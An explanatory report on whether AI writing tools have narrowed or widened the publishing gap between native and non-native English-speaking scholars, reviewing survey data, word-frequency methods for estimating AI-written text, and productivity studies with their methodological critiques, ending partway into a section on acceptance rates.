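# Whether AI Writing Tools Widen or Narrow the Gap Between English and Non-English Scholars

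## What it costs to publish research in English

In the early twentieth century, scientists used English, French and German about equally for international work. English became the common language during the 1970s, according to *Bioinformatics en Español* (2026), partly because the universities and journals that multiplied after the Second World War used it. English-language titles now make up over 95% of the natural science journals and about 90% of the social science journals in one leading index, according to figures cited in *Linguistic challenges of writing papers in English for scholarly publication* (Zhang, Eto and Cui, 2025). Scholars whose first language is not English therefore do much of their professional reading and writing in a second language.

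Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, non-English scholars have had a cheap alternative to a human editor. AI writing tools use a large language model (LLM) to draft, edit or translate text, and they can turn a rough draft into fluent academic English in seconds. AI detectors, which estimate whether an AI model wrote a text, spread soon afterwards, and so did suspicion of prose that looks machine-made. Whether the tools have narrowed or widened the gap between English and non-English scholars depends partly on how wide it was before.

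### Hours, rejections and revisions

The most detailed measurement from before ChatGPT is in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023). Between June and October 2021, the team surveyed 908 researchers in ecology, evolutionary biology, conservation biology and related fields who had each published at least one English-language paper as first author. They chose eight nationalities to separate the effect of language from the effect of national wealth. Bangladesh, Nepal and Japan have low English proficiency, while Bolivia, Ukraine and Spain have moderate proficiency. Of these six countries, only Japan and Spain are rich. The native English speakers came from Nigeria and Britain, where English is an official language.

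Respondents reported how long their latest paper took to draft and how long the last article they read took to understand. Because experience affects the answers, the clearest comparison is among researchers who had published exactly one paper in English.

| Researchers with one English-language paper | Native speakers | Moderate-proficiency nationalities | Low-proficiency nationalities |
|---|---|---|---|
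| Extra time to read a paper | baseline | 46.6% | 90.8% |
| Extra time to write a first draft | baseline | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| Have had a paper rejected because of the English | 14.4% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| At least often have to improve the English in revision | 3.4% | 42.5% | 42.6% |

Non-native English speakers were about 2.5 times as likely as native speakers to have a paper rejected because of its language, and 12.5 times as likely to be asked frequently to fix their English. By one estimate, slower reading alone can take up to 19.1 extra working days of a doctoral student's year. About 30% of early-career Japanese and Spanish respondents often or always skipped English-language conferences because of the language, and about half avoided giving talks at them.

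All of these figures are self-reports from one field. A rejection counts as language-related if the researcher remembers it that way, though the editor may have had other reasons. The sample also leaves out people who gave up on research or never managed to publish in English, so the figures would understate the true burden. Amano and colleagues suspect that the writing penalty disappears among experienced researchers because those who found English hardest have already left.

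The applied linguist Ken Hyland argued in *Academic publishing and the myth of linguistic injustice* (2016) that dividing writers into native and non-native is crude and hides how hard academic prose also is for novices who grew up with English. The surveys he reviewed gave mixed results. Among 250 Swiss academics in one of them, 41% saw a slight disadvantage in using English, 27% saw an advantage and 24% saw no effect. Studies of journal decisions did show lower acceptance rates for submissions from non-English-speaking countries, but the researchers had inferred English skill from the corresponding author's address and could not separate the effect of language from that of research funding or training.

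Amano and colleagues asked native speakers with equally short publication records the same questions, so their comparison does not rely on non-native authors' guesses about their English-speaking peers. The answers still come from memory, and the team did not examine the manuscripts. Experiments are needed to test whether reviewers mark down identical research for its English. Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) offer early evidence in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*.

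### The price of an editor

Ramírez-Castañeda (2020), in *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers*, surveyed 49 Colombian biologists who held doctorates or were working towards them. Of these, 93.9% had asked someone to edit their English as a favour and 59.2% had paid for editing. She also found what major scientific publishers charged in October 2018 to edit or translate a text of 3,000 words, about the length of an article. Either service cost between a quarter and a half of a monthly doctoral salary in Colombia, which was then $947.

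Ramírez-Castañeda's respondents estimated that a paper took them 211 working hours to write in English and 115 in Spanish, a difference of about 97 hours. Her sample was small and recruited partly through Twitter, and she had no native speakers for comparison, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale. An author who needs favours for every paper also comes to depend on whoever grants them. She cites one reviewer who told a manuscript's authors that they needed "a native English-speaking co-author".

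Editing is expensive because it takes hours of skilled work. In *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?* (August, Gray and colleagues, 2026), a professional copyeditor spent about four hours on each of two draft papers by Ugandan researchers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 732 Chinese academics and graduate students in science and engineering and found that they commonly used paid editing, online tools and help from peers. Researchers who cannot pay tend to go without. In the 2021 survey by Amano and colleagues, Japanese researchers tended to use professional services, while Bangladeshi and Nepali researchers had neither paid nor informal help with most of their papers.

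Journals did little to share the burden. *Academic publishing requires linguistically inclusive policies* (Arenas-Castro, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the author guidelines of 736 biology journals in late 2021 and surveyed their editors-in-chief, of whom 262 replied. Two journals stated that they would not reject a manuscript solely for its English. The guidelines of 58% of the journals referred authors to commercial editing services, and 1% mentioned free, in-depth help such as mentoring or professional editing. Nearly half of the editors nonetheless said that their journals offered free editing. The team's preferred explanation is that editors define editing support more loosely. Either way, authors relying on the guidelines alone would rarely have known that free help existed. Several of the inclusive policies were less common at journals with higher impact factors,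 a measure of how often other papers cite a journal.

### Five gaps

"The gap" between English and non-English scholars covers several differences, which need not move together.

- The effort gap is the extra time, money and strain that a non-native author spends on the same piece of work.
- The output gap is the difference in how many papers the two groups produce.
- The acceptance gap is the difference in how often journals and conferences accept what they submit.
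- The recognition gap is the difference in the credit that published work earns, in citations, prestige and career rewards.
- The influence gap is the difference in whose questions and ideas other researchers take up.

The size of the publication gap between native and non-native English speakers depends on whether researchers count only papers in English. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap*, counted the papers of the same 908 respondents. They estimated from a model that, at an average career length, non-native speakers had published about a third fewer English-language papers than native speakers of the same gender, discipline and national income level. When the team added papers in other languages, the shortfall disappeared for nationalities with low English proficiency, and those with moderate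 proficiency had published roughly a fifth more than native speakers. The shortfall in English papers still matters for careers because hiring and funding committees often count only those papers.

If an AI tool removed all of the Colombian biologist's 97 extra hours, she would no longer have to work longer than native English speakers to publish a paper. She would catch up with them in output only if she used the time to write more papers and they did not increase their own output by as much. If everyone submits more papers to journals with a fixed number of places, rejections will rise for everyone, and the gap in acceptance rates may widen. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* that this could happen if editors rely more on an author's reputation and institution as signs of quality once anyone can produce polished prose.

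The influence gap matters to AI values research, the study of which values AI systems should follow and how to find, teach and test them. Scholars in that field also publish largely in English, so the burden of writing in English helps determine who takes part. Those who don't take part have less say in pluralistic alignment, the attempt to design AI systems that reflect people's differing values instead of a single set.

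### Guessing an author's language

Researchers could ask respondents to the 2021 survey what language they had learned at home, but Amano and colleagues call it almost impossible to collect accurate information on authors' language backgrounds in a study of a million papers. Most large studies instead use the country of an author's institution as a proxy for the author's language.

Using the country where scholars work as a proxy for their language misclassifies some of them. A scholar who grew up in China, learned English at school and now works in California is counted as an English speaker. A British scholar with a post in Beijing is counted as a non-English speaker, although he has never had to write a paper in a second language. Safari and Babaei (2026), in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, acknowledge both kinds of error and treat the country only as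 a description of the setting in which an author works.

The Californian case is more serious because it is so common. The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026) reports that 309,759 China-born people worked in science and engineering occupations in the United States in 2023. According to board figures quoted by the Association of American Universities (AAU), 57% of computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates working in the United States were born abroad. Some of them grew up speaking English, but many did not.

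Misclassifying authors' native language usually makes the difference between language groups look smaller than it is. If an AI tool saved native authors 10 hours a paper and non-native authors 50, and 40% of the authors at American institutions were non-native, the American average would be 26 hours. Comparing that average with one from a country whose authors are all non-native would show a difference of 24 hours, when the true difference between the language groups is 40. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists...*, point to this dilution in their own results, which are based on two million biomedical papers.

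Researchers also define English-speaking countries differently. Liu and colleagues include any country where at least 20% of people speak English. The strict definition in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) covers eight countries, including Singapore and South Africa, which Safari and Babaei count as non-English. Kusumegi and colleagues use names combined with institutions, but a Korean surname is weak evidence of the first language of someone who grew up in Toronto. Countries also differ in research money, training and career incentives, so differences between them never reflect language alone.

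### Difference-in-differences

To find out whether AI tools changed a gap, many of these studies compare the change over time in one group with the change in another. The method is called difference-in-differences. Here is an example with invented numbers, in papers per author per year:

| Authors' institutions | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 3.0 | 3.3 | +0.3 |
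| Other countries | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |

Comparing the two groups after ChatGPT shows only that the second group still publishes less. Comparing the second group with its own past attributes its whole rise of 0.6 papers to AI, including the part due to whatever raised everyone's output in those years. Difference-in-differences subtracts the first group's rise from the second's, 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the gap has shrunk from 1.0 paper to 0.7.

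Researchers usually get this number from a regression, which also lets them adjust for field, journal or team size. For the table above, the regression is papers = 3.0 − 1.0 × N + 0.3 × A + 0.3 × N × A. N is 1 for authors in other countries and 0 for the rest, and A is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before. The last coefficient, which applies only when N and A are both 1, is the difference-in-differences.

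The 0.3 measures ChatGPT's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it, an assumption called parallel trends. If universities in the second group had been expanding, and its authors would have gained 0.2 more papers than the others anyway, ChatGPT would account for only 0.1. Researchers check the assumption by looking at whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. Safari and Babaei had only two earlier years of data, which they say gives the assumption limited support.

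ChatGPT also reached both groups at once, so neither is a true control group. The method measures how much more one group changed than the other, which is not enough on its own to determine how much AI changed either. A result of zero could mean that AI helped nobody or that it helped both groups equally.

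## Who uses AI to write papers, and how that is measured

Authors almost never declare that they used AI. Researchers at Peking University searched more than 75,000 papers from 2023 onwards and found 76 that did, or 0.1%, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026). Yet 70% of the journals had clear rules on disclosure. Researchers therefore have to estimate which scholars use AI writing tools, usually from the words in their papers.

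### Treating papers as a mixture

LLMs overuse certain words. After ChatGPT's release, the chance that a sentence in the peer reviews of one machine-learning conference contained "meticulous" rose 35-fold, as Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, found. They used such shifts to estimate the AI fraction, the share of sentences that an AI model wrote or heavily altered. If *a* is the AI fraction, then for any word:

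observed frequency = (1 − *a*) × human frequency + *a* × AI frequency

Suppose that a marker word occurs in 0.1% of human sentences and 3% of AI sentences, and that a researcher finds it in 0.68% of the sentences in this year's papers. If *a* is the share of sentences that an AI model wrote or heavily altered, then 0.68 = (1 − *a*) × 0.1 + *a* × 3, which gives *a* = 0.58 / 2.9 = 0.2, or about a fifth of the sentences.

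These invented numbers also show why the method works for a large collection but not for a single text. In the example, 97% of AI sentences lack the marker word, and about 12% of the sentences that contain it were written by people, so nobody could reliably judge one sentence by it. But in 100,000 sentences, the researcher would expect the word 680 times if *a* is 0.2 and 535 times if it is 0.15, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

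A single word could also become more common because of a new topic or a passing fashion, so Liang and colleagues used all the non-technical adjectives in the texts. For each sentence they calculated P, the probability that a human would write a sentence with those adjectives and without the others, and Q, the same probability for an AI model. Their estimate is the value of *a* that makes the whole collection most probable, found by maximizing the sum of log[(1 − *a*)P + *a*Q] over all sentences. The human frequencies came from reviews written before ChatGPT. To get the AI frequencies, they gave a model the reviewers' instructions and had it write reviews. Kusumegi and colleagues applied the same idea to preprint abstracts.

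The calculation treats words as independent, which they are not. To check how much this matters, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, mixed human and AI text in known proportions from 0% to 25% AI. Their estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true proportion. In a separate test, light AI proofreading raised the estimated fraction by about one point, restructuring a text raised it to about 50%, and fully AI-generated text gave estimates as high as 97%. A scholar who uses ChatGPT only to correct grammar will therefore add little to the estimated AI fraction.

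### Two million biomedical papers

Liu and colleagues used this method on the introductions and discussions of 2,059,622 biomedical papers accepted between 2021 and 2024, grouped by the country of the first author's institution. The AI fraction rose from 0.038 to 0.193 (15.5 percentage points) in non-English-speaking countries and from 0.057 to 0.171 (11.4 points) in English-speaking countries.

The team then ran a difference-in-differences regression that adjusted for journal, subfield and the numbers of authors, references and sentences. The estimated extra rise in non-English-speaking countries was about two percentage points. This is smaller than the raw difference of four points, at least partly because the regression averages over 2023 and 2024, when use was still climbing. The two groups had followed similar paths in 2021 and 2022, which supports the assumption of parallel trends.

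AI use also rose more in countries where people speak English less well. A country's rise had a rank correlation of −0.652 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) with its score on the EF English Proficiency Index, which is based on adults who take a particular English test. The AI fraction rose from 0.05 to 0.08 in papers from the Netherlands, which ranks first on the index, and from 0.04 to 0.14 in papers from China, which ranks 91st.

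An early version of Liu and colleagues' study reported growth of about 400% in non-English-speaking countries and 183% in English-speaking ones. Those percentages are misleading because they divide by a baseline that is mostly measurement noise. Very few authors could have used an LLM to write a paper before ChatGPT, yet Liang and colleagues' 2025 study estimated AI-text fractions of 2.4% to 3.4% for November 2022, which matched the method's false positive rate on human writing. If that error had been 1% in both of Liu and colleagues' groups, the same rises would have been growth of 1,550% and 1,140%. The absolute rise was about a third larger in non-English-speaking countries than in English-speaking ones, but the reported percentages made it look more than twice as large.

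The noise was also greater for English-speaking countries, probably because fluent writers already used more of the words that LLMs favour. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) found that in 2022, 92% of papers from countries where most people are native English speakers contained at least one word from its list of markers, against 79% of papers from the rest of the world. A higher baseline makes the same rise look smaller as a percentage.

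Liu and colleagues' grouping of countries may instead have hidden part of the difference. They counted a country as English-speaking if at least 20% of its population spoke English, which put South Korea, India, Pakistan and Egypt in that group. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 85% of South Korea's papers in 2025 showed signs of AI help, the highest share of any country in their data, followed by China (82%), Taiwan (80%) and Iran (78%). The figure was 39% for the United States and 28% for Britain. Overall, they found signs of AI in 37% of papers from countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% of papers from elsewhere.

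These percentages count papers with any trace of AI, so they are higher than the share of sentences that Liu and colleagues reported. English proficiency does not fully explain the differences between countries. Japan has low proficiency, but its figure was only 55%, possibly because Japanese researchers already regularly used professional editors.

### Career stage, institution and output

Liu and colleagues also compared authors by seniority and by the rank of their institution. They analyzed first authors, who usually draft the paper, separately from corresponding authors, who usually supervise it. The increases below are based on their regression results.

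| Rise in AI fraction after ChatGPT, in percentage points | Non-English-speaking countries | English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|
| First author, under 15 years of publishing | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| First author, 15 years or more | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Corresponding author, under 15 years | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Corresponding author, 15 years or more | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| First author outside the top 100 institutions | 7.9 | 6.1 |
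| First author at a top 100 institution | 5.9 | 3.8 |

Among first authors in non-English-speaking countries, seniority apparently made almost no difference to how much they used AI to draft papers. Among corresponding authors, junior researchers increased their use more than senior ones everywhere.

Institutional rank mattered about as much as language. Authors at lower-ranked institutions in English-speaking countries increased their use of AI as much as authors at top institutions elsewhere. Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, also found higher rates at lower-ranked institutions than at elite universities, and identified economic development and closeness to English as key predictors of regional differences. Elite universities may offer better editing support, or their staff may be warier of AI, but neither study can distinguish between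 these explanations.

First authors who had published AI research before 2023 showed an additional rise of 1.6 percentage points in non-English-speaking countries and 0.3 points in English-speaking ones. Computer scientists in general use the tools heavily. Liang and colleagues' 2025 study put the AI fraction of computer science abstracts at 22.5% by September 2024, compared with 7.7% in mathematics.

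Liu and colleagues also asked whether authors who used more AI published more. They followed scientists who published both before and after ChatGPT's release and compared how many papers each published in 2021–2022 and 2023–2024. A rise of 10 percentage points in an author's AI fraction was associated with about 0.25 more papers for first authors and 0.33 more for corresponding authors. Output fell slightly on average, perhaps because the pandemic's boost to publishing had ended. Authors in English-speaking countries fared better than others, but this advantage narrowed as AI use rose and was not statistically significant among the heaviest users.

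That is modest evidence for a narrower output gap. The comparison covers only the quarter of first authors active in 2021–2022 who published again in the later period. The team also measured each author's AI use by the highest AI fraction among their papers in each period. An author with five papers has more chances of a high AI fraction than an author with one, so publishing more would raise measured AI use even if the author's habits stayed the same. Authors with more ambition or funding might also publish more and adopt new tools sooner.

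### Why estimates run from 14% to 89%

Other researchers look for words that suddenly became more common than earlier trends predicted. They avoid generating AI text themselves because the result would then depend on the model and prompt they chose. Using the word-frequency method, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* that authors had used LLMs on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024.

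This is a minimum, since many AI-edited abstracts contain none of the marker words. Holzwarth and colleagues calculated a tighter minimum. If a share *q* of papers contains a word, and a share *p* would have contained it without AI, then at least (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) of papers were written with AI help. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%, so the minimum is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. With a large enough set of words, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one, and the minimum comes close to the true value. Their estimate for full papers was 52% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025.

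Long papers can distort such estimates, because a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, tried the method on the full text of astronomy papers, which have grown longer over the past decade. The estimate was 47% using marker words and 51% using neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which LLMs have no reason to favour. To remove the effect of length, Holzwarth and colleagues had also repeated their analysis on random 255-word passages. In December 2025, 68% of such passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections showed signs of AI. AI use in biomedicine is therefore widespread even if 89% is too high.

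Saad and Ting counted marker words in proportion to each paper's length and calibrated their model on 392 papers whose authors had declared AI use. They estimated that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 carried traces of AI, with every variant of the analysis giving at least 36%, and that 87% did in the first half of 2026. AI-assisted papers used marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times in 2026, partly because authors had learned to avoid words like "delve". Anyone who assumes this rate is constant will therefore underestimate recent use.

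The comparison between countries is the least reliable part of these estimates. Since 92% of papers from majority-native countries already contained a marker word in 2022, Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate for that group depends on the remaining 8%, and small errors in the predicted trend change it a lot. The estimate for Australia, for example, was 31%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points.

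### What fluent writers can hide

Kobak and colleagues point out that native English speakers may use AI as often as everyone else but be better at removing its unnatural wording. Word counts would then miss more of their use, and the difference between countries would partly reflect how well authors edit. Kobak and colleagues suspect that true use is closer to the highest figures they found, which came from groups such as Chinese computational researchers, who may edit the AI's output least.

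AI editing may also change some authors' prose more than others'. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, studied 21.36 million abstracts and found that the style of Chinese and Japanese authors changed much more in 2024 than that of German and French authors. When they had LLMs polish abstracts by Chinese and by native English authors, both sets shifted in the same direction, but by different amounts. Equal use can therefore change texts unequally, which would exaggerate the difference in AI use between countries wherever AI changes non-native prose more. Using country as a proxy for native language has the opposite effect, because it counts Chinese scholars in California as English speakers. Nobody has measured either error, so it is not clear which is larger.

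Surveys could help measure AI use because they do not depend on word choice. Holzwarth and colleagues collected ten. In one that *Nature* published in 2025, 28% of 5,229 researchers had used AI to edit a paper, and 8% had used it to write a first draft. In a survey by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, more than 70% used it for writing help such as copyediting and translation, although at most 557 people answered the question. That figure is close to Holzwarth and colleagues' own estimate of 77% for biomedical papers that year. But their collection does not break the answers down by first language, so it cannot show whether native English speakers use AI more than their papers suggest.

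### Price and access

AI is far cheaper than the human editing it replaces. Adrian Wallwork, who teaches scientific communication to doctoral students from around the world, writes in *Do research AI rules disadvantage non-native English scientists?* that reliable American agencies charge nearly $550 to edit a typical 4,000-word article, and European ones perhaps half that. When OpenAI introduced a paid version of ChatGPT in 2023, it cost $20 a month, so a year's subscription cost less than half as much as one American edit. There are also free versions.

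Even so, some of Wallwork's former students had not switched to AI. One in Iraq spent 17% of a month's salary on editing a paper and did not trust AI. Colleagues there had started sending papers to Indian editors and adding co-authors to share the cost. A researcher in Pakistan reported little use of AI and a preference for local editors, who charged a sixth of the American price. In Kenya, researchers mostly relied on the free versions of ChatGPT and the grammar checker Grammarly because they could not afford the paid ones. These are individual accounts from around 2024, and habits may have changed since. In Iran, which borders Iraq and Pakistan, 78% of papers showed signs of AI help by 2025.

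Iran's figure is striking because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there or in China. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2025), whom Liu and colleagues cite, report in *Where there's a will there's a way* that scientists use ChatGPT more in countries that ban it than in those that allow it. Chinese authors also have domestic alternatives such as DeepSeek. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek changed abstracts in the same way as ChatGPT, so word counts should also detect its use. Official bans therefore do not seem to have kept many scholars in these countries from using AI.

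Much less is known about the poorest countries. Liu and colleagues left out countries with fewer than 100 papers a year in their data, and none of the 20 countries that Holzwarth and colleagues list is in Africa. Both teams also studied only published papers, so their data leave out scholars who could not afford an editor or a good AI tool and gave up on an English manuscript.

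## Whether AI help leads to more papers and more recognition

Biomedical authors whose papers showed more AI use also published slightly more, but ambition or funding could explain both. To better isolate the tools' effect, Kusumegi and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025) followed individual authors month by month and checked whether their output rose after they apparently started using AI.

### Gains after a first flagged abstract

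The team collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics, computer science and economics. Another 676,000 came from SSRN, an archive for the social sciences, law and the humanities, and 221,000 came from the biology archive bioRxiv. The team left out arXiv's papers on AI itself because that field was growing rapidly for other reasons.

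They then estimated the AI fraction of each abstract and flagged those posted after December 2022 with a fraction above 0.1. Authors counted as adopters from the month of their first flagged abstract onward. The comparison group was authors with no flagged abstracts, each assigned a random month as a stand-in adoption date. All 168,553 authors had posted at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021, so the results don't cover newcomers.

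Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI writing tools went on to post 36.2% more preprints than non-adopters on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN, after accounting for earlier differences between the groups. In their supplement, a simpler regression gives gains of 0.83, 0.66 and 0.55 papers a year, respectively, compared with 2022 averages of 2.38, 1.65 and 1.83 papers per author in the sample.

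To see whether non-native authors gained more, the team guessed each author's background from name and institution.

| Rise in preprints after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| East Asian names, all institutions | 43.0% | 70.9% | 70.1% |
| Caucasian names, all institutions | 25.7% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

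The article's text reports gains of 43.0% to 89.3% for Asian-named authors at Asian institutions, against 23.7% to 46.2% for Caucasian-named authors in English-speaking countries. The figure behind the table puts the low end for the Asian-named authors at 37.7% instead of 43.0%. The 37.7% is probably right, because the text mentions an extra gain from working in Asia only for bioRxiv and SSRN.

Names are a rough guide to a scholar's first language. The two programs that sorted the names were each about 85% accurate in tests. The "Caucasian" group also includes Germans, Italians and Russians, who mostly learned English at school. Kusumegi and colleagues expect such errors to make the difference between language groups look smaller than it is.

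On bioRxiv and SSRN, Asian-named authors at American, British, Canadian and Australian institutions gained less than those in Asia, but the difference was statistically significant only on bioRxiv. This fits the idea that an author's own language matters more than the country where they work. It would also fit other differences between Asian-named and Caucasian-named scholars, such as field or pressure to publish.

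### Why a first flag produces a rise by itself

The more serious weakness is the adoption date. An author can become an adopter only by posting a paper, so the date depends on the output that the study is meant to explain. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) worked out the consequences in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*.

Suppose a useless detector flags each paper at random with a probability of 0.2. If an author posts *n* papers in a month, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one paper, 36% for two and 49% for three. The first month with a flag, which is counted as the month of adoption, therefore tends to be a busy one. The month before it has no flagged papers, and months without a flag tend to be quiet. If papers arrive at random around a steady average, such months contain on average 80% of the author's normal output.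 Months after adoption can have flagged papers or not, so output returns to normal. This is a rise of 1/0.8 − 1, or 25%, over the month before adoption, although the author has not changed. For a flag probability of *p*, the false gain is 1/(1 − *p*) − 1.

Renault and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100,000 authors whose productivity never changed. When they dated each author's adoption of AI by the first flagged paper, the standard test showed a rise in productivity 99.8% of the time. When they chose the dates at random, it showed a rise 4.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

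They then repeated the study on real arXiv data. A detector like the original one gave an average rise of about 43% after adoption. Flagging every abstract that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45%, and flagging abstracts at random gave about 35%. The detector also gave a rise of about 12% in data from 2020 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed.

The false gain grows with the share of papers that the detector flags, so it could also distort the comparison between language groups. If the detector randomly flagged 30% of abstracts from Asian institutions and 10% of those from English-speaking countries, the false gains would be 43% and 11%. These rates are hypothetical, but papers from non-English-speaking countries do contain more AI text. The study's headline percentages should be less distorted than this example suggests, because they compare output after adoption with all earlier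 months, including those of 2022, when no paper could be flagged.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied in August. They accept that the artefact is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. When they set a random flag to fire as often as their detector, on 14.7% of papers, the detector still showed a rise about 13% larger. They also tried designs that the artefact cannot inflate:

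- Authors with a flagged abstract in 2023 posted 17.3% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. This comparison has no control group, so it includes any general rise in posting.
- A comparison with a control group that included future adopters gave a gain of about 7%. The team regards this as a minimum, because AI would also have raised the output of the future adopters once they started using it.

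The same tests on data from before ChatGPT found no rise. Kusumegi and colleagues now claim only that the association is positive. They do not insist on its size or say that AI caused it. They did not recalculate the gains by name or institution, so it is unclear how much of the difference between Asian-named and Caucasian-named authors would remain after such a recalculation.

### Published papers and whole groups

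In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025, updated October 2026), Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch counted peer-reviewed English-language articles in economics, psychology and other social sciences, because a preprint may never pass peer review. They classified authors as AI-assisted if twelve marker words, such as "delve", took up a larger share of their titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022. They paired each of these 53,709 authors with a similar author who did not meet that test, matching on earlier output, journal prestige, career length, field and how close the country's language is to English.

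By 2025, AI-assisted authors were publishing 72% more than the authors they were matched with. The gain was 97% in countries whose languages are far from English, such as China, Japan and Turkey, compared with 57% in the United States, Britain and four other English-speaking countries. Since the average author in the sample published 0.64 papers in 2022, a 72% gain is about half a paper a year.

These figures are probably too high as well. An author who had never used a marker word would count as AI-assisted if one appeared in any later title or abstract, so authors with more papers had more chances to qualify, as in Liu and colleagues' study. Matching authors on their output before 2023 does not correct for this. The distortion would also be larger where AI text is more common, so it could account for some of the difference between the two groups of countries. The team estimated a gain of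 at least 52% under each of several stricter definitions of AI use, but those definitions also depend on what authors published after 2022.

English-only data can also make a change of language look like a rise in output. A Turkish sociologist who used to write half of her articles in Turkish and now writes them all in English would appear to have doubled her output, though she would have produced no more research than before. The switch could still help her career.

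Lin and colleagues also ran a check that does not rely on flagging AI use. They measured how much more complex each author's vocabulary had become, a change that AI polishing also produced in their experiments. Among authors whose vocabulary had become more complex, non-native authors' output improved relative to that of native authors. Publishing more papers does not in itself raise an author's average complexity, but authors can also adopt longer words without AI.

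By contrast, Kwon and Yang (2025), in *Large Language Models in Academia*, found that native English speakers pulled further ahead of their non-native colleagues in output. They followed 4,582 computer scientists at 194 leading American universities, who wrote 218,723 papers between 2019 and 2024. Output rose by about 8% after LLMs arrived, with 3.2% growth in 2023 and 12.8% in 2024, and junior scholars gained more than senior ones. Safari and Babaei cite the study for the weaker claim that the growth in publications did not close the output gap.

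The studies differ in whom they compare. Non-native English speakers with posts at leading American universities have usually written in English for years and may gain less from a language tool than scholars in Ankara or Chengdu. Computer science also includes AI research, which Kusumegi and colleagues removed from their arXiv data, so changes in who works on AI could affect the result.

Kwon and Yang also compared whole language groups, whereas Kusumegi's and Filimonovic's teams compared adopters with non-adopters. A large gain among adopters may change their group's average only slightly. Suppose native authors publish 3.0 papers a year and non-native authors 2.0. If 15% of the native authors adopt AI and gain 10%, while 30% of the non-native authors adopt it and gain 20%, the averages rise to 3.045 and 2.12, and the gap shrinks only from 1.0 to 0.925.

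*Conversion Without Redistribution* (2026), a July preprint, tests for such a shift between countries. It counts articles by country, year and subfield in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. Five of its ten subfields, including education and marketing, depend heavily on prose, and the other five, including organic chemistry and geometry, depend on it less. It records a zero where a country had published nothing, so that the country's first papers in a subfield count as growth.

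If AI writing tools had helped poorer countries publish more, those countries' output should have grown relative to that of rich countries after 2022, especially in prose-heavy subfields. The estimated effect was about −2%, with a 95% range of roughly −9% to +5%. The better-established poorer countries at first appeared to have gained more, but they had already been catching up before ChatGPT, and the effect vanished once the researchers allowed for that trend.

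This study groups countries by income, so it does not test the language gap directly. It compares "disadvantaged" countries, which the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income, with high-income countries. Nigeria, whose researchers counted as native English speakers in the 2021 survey by Amano and colleagues, is disadvantaged, while Japan is in the comparison group. China, where about four in five biomedical papers now show signs of AI help, is too rich to count as disadvantaged. If AI had greatly helped Chinese, Japanese and Korean authors, their gains would not have counted as gains for the disadvantaged group, and the Japanese and Korean gains would have lowered the study's estimate of that group's relative gain.

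The evidence supports a modest gain in output for people who use AI. The estimates of 7% to 17% are more credible than those of 36% to 97% because their designs rule out the false gain that can come from dating adoption by an author's first paper flagged for AI use. Non-native authors probably gained more than native ones, but nearly all the measurements behind that conclusion would exaggerate the difference. It is still unclear whether the output gap between the two groups has narrowed.

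### Acceptance when polish stops signalling quality

An author can publish more papers even as journals accept a smaller share of what she submits. If she used to submit four papers a year and publish two, and now submits eight and publishes three, her output has risen by half while her acceptance rate has fallen from 50% to 38%.

Kusumegi and colleagues came closer to acceptance by tracing which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They related this to how complex the abstract was, using a standard readability formula with its sign reversed:

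complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

In this formula, adding 0.2 syllables to the average word raises the score by about 17 points, as much as making every sentence 17 words longer.

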